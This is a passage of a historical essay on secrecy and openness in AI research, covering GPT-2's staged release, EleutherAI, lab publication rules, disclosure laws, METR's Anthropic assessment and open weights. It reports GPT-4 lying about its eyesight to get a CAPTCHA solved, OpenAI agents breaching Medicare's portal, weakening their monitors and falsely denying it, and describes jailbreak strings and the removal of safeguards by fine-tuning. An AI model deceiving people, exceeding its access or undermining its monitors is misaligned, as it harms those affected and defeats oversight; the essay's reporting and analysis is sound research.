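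This argument rested on the urgency of preparing for later models. It answers the complaint that GPT-2 was weak, since a weak model is a low-risk one to practise on. It does not address the complaint about research, or the possibility that people who decide one warning was exaggerated will ignore the next. The critics were also partly right about publicity. Cameron said OpenAI had wanted the decision to be symbolic as well as to prevent misuse, and it could only be symbolic if people heard about it.

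### Copies, and Leahy's change of mind

The delay would last only until somebody else released a comparable model. Shevlane estimated that the computing needed to train one cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which many laboratories could afford.

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI took about two months to build Grover, which it announced in late May. The team designed Grover to generate fake news so that it could study how to detect it. Readers found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team published its code and smaller models but at first gave the largest only to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the project's lead author, checked these researchers by googling their names. Zellers told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers could not prepare defences against a model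 they had never studied.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced on 6 June that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would release the copy on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 making it, and Google had given him computing time that he valued at about $43,000. He suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him; he told Shevlane it was "much cooler to do something scary". Bostrom had warned in 2011 that hiding information can draw attention to it.

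OpenAI staff, including policy director Jack Clark, spent an hour explaining the dangers to Leahy, but he still intended to publish his model. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then argued to him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that laboratories would one day build dangerous systems and would need to be able to delay them without ridicule or pressure from competitors. This persuaded Leahy completely. On 13 June he announced that he would keep the model private, although he still stood by most of his original case for releasing it.

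His decision had little direct effect, because his copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had published. Some LessWrong readers thought this made the decision easy, and that respectful attention from well-known people had influenced him as much as their arguments. Others thought he had avoided the unilateralist's curse by asking for objections before acting alone.

In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They and their colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted to let others build on the model and to show that a malicious group could easily make such a model too. They had used $500,000 of free computing, mostly on nine further attempts that were no better than the first. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have made the model for under $10,000.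 In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that let users specify the style of the text. Grover's team released its largest model the same month, on the grounds that similar ones were already public.

All of these projects ran on Google's cloud computing service, and Google had donated computing to Leahy, the Brown students and Grover's team. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted researchers to publish work that used its specialised chips, because companies that built on the research would then have to rent those chips. A hardware supplier can benefit from spreading a model that its developer is trying to hold back.

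Several companies cooperated. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs trained similar models and held back the larger versions until OpenAI released its own, though AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters but released only the code. Companies can stop their employees from publishing, but universities rarely can, and academics need papers to advance their careers. Some companies also wanted to avoid bad publicity, so their restraint is only partial evidence that they accepted the norm.

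Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. For four to seven months, a malicious person could not have downloaded a model comparable to the full GPT-2. Most of the groups that could have ended this delay chose not to, but their restraint could not stop others from ending it, as Bostrom and colleagues had predicted in 2016.

Closer cooperation with academics might have extended the period before GPT-2 was copied, since many of those who copied the model did so because they had no access to it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later suggested that a neutral board should choose who receives early access, so that researchers would not have to fear that a developer would cut them off for reporting unflattering results.

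### When publication helps the defence

Zellers and the Salesforce team both argued that defenders need access to dangerous models. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), both at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked when this is true. They pointed out that researchers had borrowed the argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually does help defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

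In other fields, disclosure can be less useful to defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Knowing the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help people build better bomb shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to these cases because it can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which a software update can't fix. If people respond to fake text by distrusting everything they read, they will also reject true statements.

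They compared what publication adds for each side:

- **Attackers** gain most if they could not have discovered the method themselves but have the skill and money to use it once it is published.
- **Defenders** gain most if they would otherwise have missed the problem, many of them will work on it, and a good solution exists that they can spread cheaply.

Attackers of middling ability gain most from published research, because the weakest cannot use it and the strongest do not need it. Shevlane and Dafoe called this middle range a "Goldilocks zone". Who benefits also depends on what a laboratory publishes. A new idea helps expert teams, code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model themselves. Withholding GPT-2's weights would probably not have stopped a government's propaganda agency, but it might have stopped a small group of fraudsters.

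Detection software, the main defence that Zellers offered, also helps attackers, who can run their fake articles through the detector and use only those that pass. Grover's team found that these articles were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their claim covered only security, and they acknowledged that other benefits of sharing might outweigh the harm. They were mainly concerned with deliberate attacks, but suggested in an appendix that the framework could also cover careless users, whom Yudkowsky had worried about since 2003. The best defence against careless use is to correct the technology itself, which may be a reason to delay publication until someone has done so.

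Their framework makes differential progress more practical to apply by replacing a general judgement about openness with questions about particular attackers and defences. People using it still have to find the answers, and for GPT-2, nobody had a good count of the attackers and OpenAI had found no clear attacks.

### GPT-3 and access for a fee

A laboratory that releases a model in stages cannot take back the versions it has already published. In 2020 OpenAI instead kept the weights of GPT-3 on its own computers and published only a paper about the model, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Approved customers paid to use GPT-3 through an API, an interface that let their software send text to the model and receive its continuation.

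This was a middle course between release and secrecy. OpenAI could see how people used the model, refuse applications it considered dangerous and cut off customers who broke its rules. It could also tighten or relax those rules over time. It had been able to look for misuse of GPT-2 only after the model's text appeared elsewhere.

The interface also brought in revenue and kept the weights from competitors, so OpenAI now had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold them. Outside researchers could test what GPT-3 wrote, but they could not study the weights to find out how it worked. OpenAI's control would last only until someone else built an equivalent model. GPT-3 was far more expensive to train than GPT-2, so it was harder for students with donated computing to copy.

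An interface protects a model only if the weights stay secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### EleutherAI's case for release

Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao in July 2020 as an online group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in public. Stella Biderman, one of its leaders, later told the US Senate that its founders thought withholding GPT-3 had hindered research on what such models could do and how they went wrong. Biderman said three of EleutherAI's models were each the world's largest open-source language model when released. The last of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in early 2022 with 20 billion parameters.

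EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021) gave three reasons for releasing one. Some safety research, especially on how models work internally, requires the weights, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. GPT-3 had also been in use for a year without causing a catastrophe, so EleutherAI thought researchers could safely study models of that size before more dangerous ones arrived.

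EleutherAI also argued that secrecy was already useless. In its view, over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that the method was simple and worked. Anyone with enough money could repeat it, and OpenAI had estimated its own lead at about six months at best. EleutherAI expected a few very dangerous groups to cause nearly all the harm, and thought they would get the technology anyway.

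Finally, it argued that delaying language models would not stop propaganda and spam, which did not depend on them. It compared charging for access in the name of safety to security theatre, precautions that look reassuring but protect nobody.

The argument about research is the strongest. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* later made a similar case, arguing that downloadable models, if they are not too capable, reduce the risk of losing control of AI because they support safety work outside the large companies. It added that such models might also help outsiders advance AI capabilities.

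The second argument is weaker. EleutherAI named six models to show that others were catching up with GPT-3, but two of them, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, were older than GPT-3 and less than a tenth of its size. EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous groups are those best able to build their own models. If Shevlane and Dafoe were right, the groups to worry about are those that can use a model but can't build one.

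Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the argument that a release does little harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Every group can say this, so they asked researchers to consider which decision they would want the whole field to make. In 2019, Leahy had accepted an argument like theirs. His two positions are compatible if the norm was only to give a developer time, since OpenAI had already had a year to study GPT-3 by then. But such a norm offers little protection from a model that would still be dangerous a year later.

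EleutherAI accepted that some models should stay private. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, 50,000 times the size of its largest, because nobody could know what it might do. It did not explain how to recognise the point between those two sizes at which release became too dangerous. Leahy soon became more cautious, and by 2022 he was running Conjecture under formal secrecy rules.

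Openness helped EleutherAI recruit. Volunteers built its models in their free time on donated computers because they wanted open access to the kind of model that OpenAI would only rent to them.

### Forecasts, and when events could test them

| Forecast | Earliest useful test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An academic quoted by Shevlane, 2019: one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two | Spring 2019 | Too optimistic on the public record; Grover took a team about two months, and Leahy's solo copy fell short |
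| EFF, February 2019: withholding GPT-2 could lead to fewer publications and an arms race between companies | Within a few years | Leading companies did become more secretive and competitive, though money was also a cause |
| Zhang, 2019: people will learn to be sceptical of machine-made text, as they did with edited photographs | No date given | Too vague to settle |
| OpenAI, November 2019: detection will get harder as models grow | The next generation of models | Supported; OpenAI withdrew a later detector in 2023 because it was too inaccurate |
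| Cameron at OpenAI, 2020: in two years it will look very odd that laboratories once released everything | 2022 | Partly right; the leading laboratories kept their best language models private, but others still released theirs |
| EleutherAI, 2021: little can stop well-funded groups from building models like GPT-3 | One to two years | Correct; by July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a model of about the same size |

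The fears about GPT-2 came too early. By 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20, as Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote that year that a person can be right about what will happen and still probably get the timing wrong. In a passage quoted in *GPT2, Five Years On*, he concluded that it is better to support a few policies that would be good in any future than to bet on one confident forecast. He also warned that proposals based on extreme risks tend to give regulators a lot of power, which governments are reluctant to give back.

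## 2023 to 2026: laboratories hide their methods and are pressed to disclose their risks

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private in 2020 but published a paper explaining how it had built the model, which helped EleutherAI begin replicating it. For GPT-4, OpenAI released a technical report in March 2023 that left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

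In the same document, OpenAI was much franker about what could go wrong. It had asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, and it published examples of what they found. In one test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on a freelance website to solve a puzzle meant to keep out software. The group that ran this test later became METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the most advanced models.

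After this, people argued about secrecy over methods separately from secrecy over risks. Laboratories published less about how they made their models, and some people who feared AGI approved. Others who feared it, including some who had once favoured secrecy, demanded to know what the models could do and what had gone wrong.

### Safety or competition?

OpenAI's two reasons are hard to separate. Anyone who thinks an AI race is dangerous can describe whatever helps a rival as a safety problem, so a company can give the same explanation whether it is protecting the public or its profits. Its motive is easier to judge when the two aims would lead to different choices.

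The day after GPT-4's release, *The Verge* asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, why OpenAI had shared so little about the model. He said that building it had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time and that many companies wanted to do the same. Safety, he said, was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", although it would become more important as models became more powerful. He also rejected OpenAI's early openness, saying, "Flat out, we were wrong." In 2016 he had privately defended sharing as a way to recruit.

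What the laboratories chose to hide also suggests a competitive motive. A model's size helps a rival estimate what it would cost to build, but is of little use to a fraudster who already has access to the model.

### DeepMind's publication rules

Google had a similar reason to regret sharing its work. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, was based on the transformer design that Google researchers had published in 2017. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2023 that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff to publish papers only after Google had turned the work into products.

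In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had further tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

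The scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A poor test result for a Google product does not help anyone build a dangerous AI, so commercial interest explains that decision much better than safety does. Safety can justify delaying publication of a flaw in a rival's model, but only until the rival has had time to fix it. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and had changed its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

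DeepMind's recruiting offers some evidence on Bostrom's prediction that laboratories that let researchers publish would have an advantage in hiring. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff. DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% by 2025–26. In the second quarter of 2023, it hired about twelve such people worldwide for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

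But a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the preceding year went to Anthropic, which publishes little about how it makes its models more capable. This is evidence against the idea that researchers left mainly to publish. Nolan's sources mentioned large pay offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and pressure to build products. Freedom to publish may have mattered more to researchers who joined DeepMind when it was mainly a scientific laboratory. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost, which suggests that a secretive laboratory can still hire very well if it offers enough in other ways.

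### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023 that it would publish much of its safety research but generally not its capability research, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This policy applied the idea of differential progress to publication more explicitly than OpenAI's 2018 charter did.

There is some evidence that Anthropic meant it. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites an employee's statement that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market, and a company is more likely to be acting for safety when secrecy hurts its business.

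Anthropic's later secrecy is harder to interpret because its commercial interests, like its safety concerns, now favor secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scored it zero on whether it discloses which of its products and services supply the most user data for training. Privacy or competition seems a more likely reason for this omission than fear of a dangerous AI. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave both safety and commercial reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious people, and some was "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information".

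### Guarding secrets from states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the laboratories were not nearly secretive enough. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that a foreign government might steal either the weights of a finished AGI, which would let it start automating AI research at once, or the methods needed to build one. He thought protecting the methods was more urgent, because researchers were already discovering them and discussing them freely. He estimated that protecting them could give American laboratories an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power as a rival.

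Aschenbrenner thought the matter was urgent and that the United States would need a comfortable lead over China so that it could slow down for safety work at the critical moment. Like Bostrom's case for closing the last stages of research, this argument works only if the leader uses its lead for safety work. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, but a government that feared China might be even less willing to pause than a company.

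Aschenbrenner's proposals help distinguish secrecy for safety from secrecy for commercial advantage. A company that only wants to stay ahead of its competitors can withhold its papers and make employees sign contracts. Protection from a foreign intelligence service requires isolated data centres, government-style vetting of staff and research in secure rooms. These measures are expensive and slow the company's work. A laboratory that stops publishing but does not pay for them is guarding its secrets mainly from other companies.

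### Why some advocates of secrecy came to fear it

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies knew a great deal about their models' abilities and risks but had only weak duties to share this knowledge with governments and none to share it with the public. They added that employees were among the few people who could warn others, but that confidentiality agreements prevented many from doing so.

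The signers asked for anonymous ways to report concerns to a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism about risks, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, so their letter was compatible with secrecy about methods, but a warning may need technical details to be convincing.

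Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had left OpenAI that spring. He had refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo explained how his views on secrecy had changed. He had once thought openness would lead to an intense race, which someone who cut corners on safety might win. He now thought rivals were already racing about as fast as they could, so announcing a milestone would make little difference. He also expected China to find out through spying, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept hidden from Congress.

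Kokotajlo guessed that laboratories typically announced an important ability three to nine months after first achieving it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they would fear a public backlash and being shut down. Meanwhile, they would use the AGI to build still more powerful systems. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

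He thought this would probably end with a superhuman AI that its makers wrongly believed they could trust. Even if the AI was obedient, the people in charge would have unprecedented power and would be tempted to abuse it. This was close to Hibbard's argument in 2008, but Hibbard had wanted developers to publish their designs, whereas Kokotajlo wanted to keep the weights from terrorists. He proposed that companies:

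- publish the scores of their best internal models once those models reached certain levels
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use
- publish an up-to-date argument for why their work is safe, and let employees criticise it in public without approval.

He estimated that this would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the safety arguments and studying the models.

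The argument is weakest where it moves from foreign spies to domestic competitors. China may learn what an American laboratory can do whether or not the public does, but American companies probably do not spy on one another as effectively. They could learn from a public scoreboard which goals are within reach, and hurry as a result. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge often raises the risk of disaster. Kokotajlo's answer works only if the companies are already taking nearly as many risks as they are willing to take.

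The same month, Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive AI, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Stix and colleagues examined internal deployment, which they defined as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They thought the most valuable use for a very capable AI might be to automate AI research. A company ahead of its competitors could use such a system to extend its lead, and might do better by keeping it to itself than by selling access.

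They also thought a model might be more dangerous inside a company than outside. The public version has training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Employees may use a version that lacks these restrictions and may have access to the company's code, its computers and the training of the next model. If the model was secretly pursuing its own goals, it could pass them on to its successor before outsiders knew either existed.

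Stix and colleagues admitted they had little evidence about what companies were doing. The clearest example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had used internally for six months before releasing it. They recommended that companies describe each powerful system to selected staff and government agencies before using it internally. This would reveal less to competitors than Kokotajlo's plan, but it would leave the decision with roughly the same small circle of executives and officials he distrusted.

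### What the law makes companies disclose

Governments have mostly demanded that companies disclose risks, while letting them keep their methods from the public. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows it. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

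| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law a year later |
| What companies publish | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model | Largely the same | Summaries of their safety plans and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
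| What officials receive | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | Largely the same | Full safety plans and model reports, and technical details on request |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with a shorter limit for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What companies may remove before publishing | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Largely the same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

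In California, a company that redacts information must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Readers can see that something is missing but cannot judge whether the redaction was necessary. The law allows redactions for both safety and commercial reasons, and the description may not show which mattered more.

SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such risks. It does not give employees the general freedom to speak publicly that the signers of the 2024 letter wanted.

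*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system to outsiders, and that few rules require companies to disclose internal development and use. California's quarterly summaries are an exception, but they go to the state's emergency services office, not the public.

### The METR assessment

METR's work with Anthropic shows that an outsider with access can learn a lot but may be able to share little of it. The two had worked together before the assessment of late 2026. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on weak evidence from a staff survey.

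From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewed researchers. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

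METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised the uncertainty as a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the process Yudkowsky had expected a seed AI to go through.

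Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its own conclusions depended on that material, so it could warn readers that they were seeing only part of the evidence.

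Anthropic did not routinely remove the most important evidence from METR's publications. METR said that the information redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had not been important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. That report examined whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. The later study was about what was making research faster, and a good answer to that would also help a competitor.

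Because the evidence was redacted, outsiders had to work backwards from the conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, tried this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's overall capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. Cotra reasoned that if only the algorithms were speeding up, they would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing matter equally, multiplying research output by *k* without adding computers requires *k*² times as much labour. Doubling or tripling output would therefore take four to nine times as much labour, and she thought ten times was plausible after months of faster progress had used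 up the easier ideas.

Cotra stressed how uncertain this was. She noted that it roughly matched informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. But readers could not check METR's reasons for crediting AI with the increase, because Anthropic had redacted them.

Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

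The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic said in its public offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotra read METR's findings as a sign that it already had.

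The public might have learned much less without METR. Most forecasters had to rely on models that companies had released, and Mowshowitz noted that the acceleration was much clearer once METR included internal ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This supports the concern that Kokotajlo and Apollo had raised in 2025. But Mowshowitz argued that people should have been less surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

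It is not clear whether safety or commerce better explains the redactions. Helping other developers go faster would leave less time for safety work and hurt a company about to sell shares. The redactions could not hide the most important fact from competitors, because METR's conclusion revealed that using AI to speed up AI research was working. In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic limited the data hazard but not the idea hazard, which may have been a reasonable trade-off for warning the public.

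One test of Anthropic's motives for the redactions would be whether it is willing to show the same evidence to people who cannot use it to compete. A second evaluator or a government laboratory could check METR's reasoning under the same confidentiality rules. If Anthropic refused to show the evidence to anyone besides METR, commercial motives would become a more likely explanation. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but he supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full version.

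Anthropic has agreed to narrower rights over publication for some later work. In October it gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, including laptops and office space. Anthropic said it could not veto what this team published and could require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. This partly answers Jessica Taylor's complaint that MIRI's secrecy hid the evidence people needed to judge whether the secrecy was warranted. Outsiders still have to trust METR, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the need for secrecy.

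### Reporting accidents

Companies can usually describe an accident without explaining how they trained the model, so they have less commercial reason to keep accidents secret than to keep methods secret. According to *Fortune*, by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running software or using websites. Most dated from May or June, so other developers and the public generally heard about them months later.

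The most serious delay was in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Information Age* reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Secrecy here protected OpenAI's reputation more clearly than anyone's safety, because an organisation that does not know about a breach cannot check what the intruder took or whether the weakness remains open.

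The new disclosure laws might not have helped. New York's had not taken effect, and California's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or a sharply increased risk of catastrophe. Each law also requires companies to notify regulators in its own jurisdiction, so a prompt report in California would not necessarily have reached the Australian government.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News reported. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The disclosure is some evidence of good faith, since it embarrasses the company and helps other laboratories look for the same behaviour, but it is weak evidence about what OpenAI has not published, because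 outsiders have no independent count of incidents to compare with its list.

### Forecasts from these years

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sutskever, 2023: within a few years it will be completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is unwise | Wrong so far; companies, researchers and governments still disagree about it |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Too early to judge; private companies still run the leading laboratories |
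| Kokotajlo, 2025: there is a good chance that someone will train AGI before the end of the decade | The period ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades |
| Kokotajlo, 2025: the leaders of an AGI project will keep it secret for longer than the usual three to nine months | Untested; no laboratory has announced a system that meets his definition |
| Stix and colleagues, 2025: companies will increasingly use their most advanced systems only internally, perhaps for as long as those systems remain in service | Partly supported; Anthropic's staff have used models that it never released, but the company still sells very capable ones |

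## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over downloadable model weights

While OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published less about how they built their models, other developers were giving finished models away. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. It called the model open source, although the licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and barred everyone from using Llama 2's output to train other language models. People then argued about whether such releases would become too dangerous, and who should decide.

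### How weights differ from ideas

A developer cannot take back weights it has published, because people who already have the file can pass it on even after a website stops offering it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, gives the example of Mistral, a French company that released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

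Released weights can't be recalled, and neither can published ideas, but someone who reads about a training method still has to pay to train a model, while someone who downloads weights already has one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices.

Flaws are also harder to fix in a downloadable model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct a flaw for every customer at once. If the model is downloadable, the company can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch, and people who exploit the flaw have a reason to keep the old one.

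Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can reverse this. Some safeguards are even easier to remove. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported that deleting one line of code disabled the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion. It also described how researchers had used downloadable models to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The method worked against closed models too, including GPT-4 and Claude, so one company's release can expose weaknesses in another's product.

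Scott Alexander now finds open weights less frightening than he expected in 2015, because people who download a model usually cannot build its successor. But fraudsters and terrorists don't need to build a successor to misuse the model they downloaded.

Fine-tuning also blurs the difference between using a model and improving it. In the discussion of *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, a 2025 post, one participant described how $4,500 of fine-tuning had made a small model competitive with leading models in high-school mathematics, though it was terrible at everything else.

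### The case for holding some models back

Seger and colleagues accepted that open-sourcing had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. They worried that the next generation of models might help non-experts make biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. They thought some of these models would be too risky to release, "at least initially", but might become safe once society had better defences.

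Like Shevlane and Dafoe in 2020, they argued that experience with open-source software was a poor guide, because a model's flaws take more time and money to study than a program's bugs and often have no clear fix.

Seger and colleagues proposed other ways to get the benefits of openness. Developers could release models in stages, give researchers and auditors special access without handing over the weights, and let the public take part in decisions about AI. These measures could provide much of the outside scrutiny that openness offers, but they are less satisfactory for people who want to spread control over AI, because the developer still holds the model and can withdraw access. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that their alternatives had shortcomings, and they wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough.

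Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also argued for limits in *Science* in May 2024. Until adequate protections existed, he, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote, governments should be ready to require access controls for exceptionally capable future systems and security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers. A developer that published its weights could not meet those requirements.

### The case for release

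In October 2023 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised a reply to such proposals, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped copy GPT-2 in 2019. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison." They accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of proprietary technology, and that public scrutiny made technology safer.

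The statement does not discuss what to do if a developer discovers a serious danger after releasing a model. Its signatories said they had different views on how developers should release AI. It is therefore better evidence of broad opposition to tight corporate control than of support for releasing every model. Much of it is compatible with Seger's proposal.

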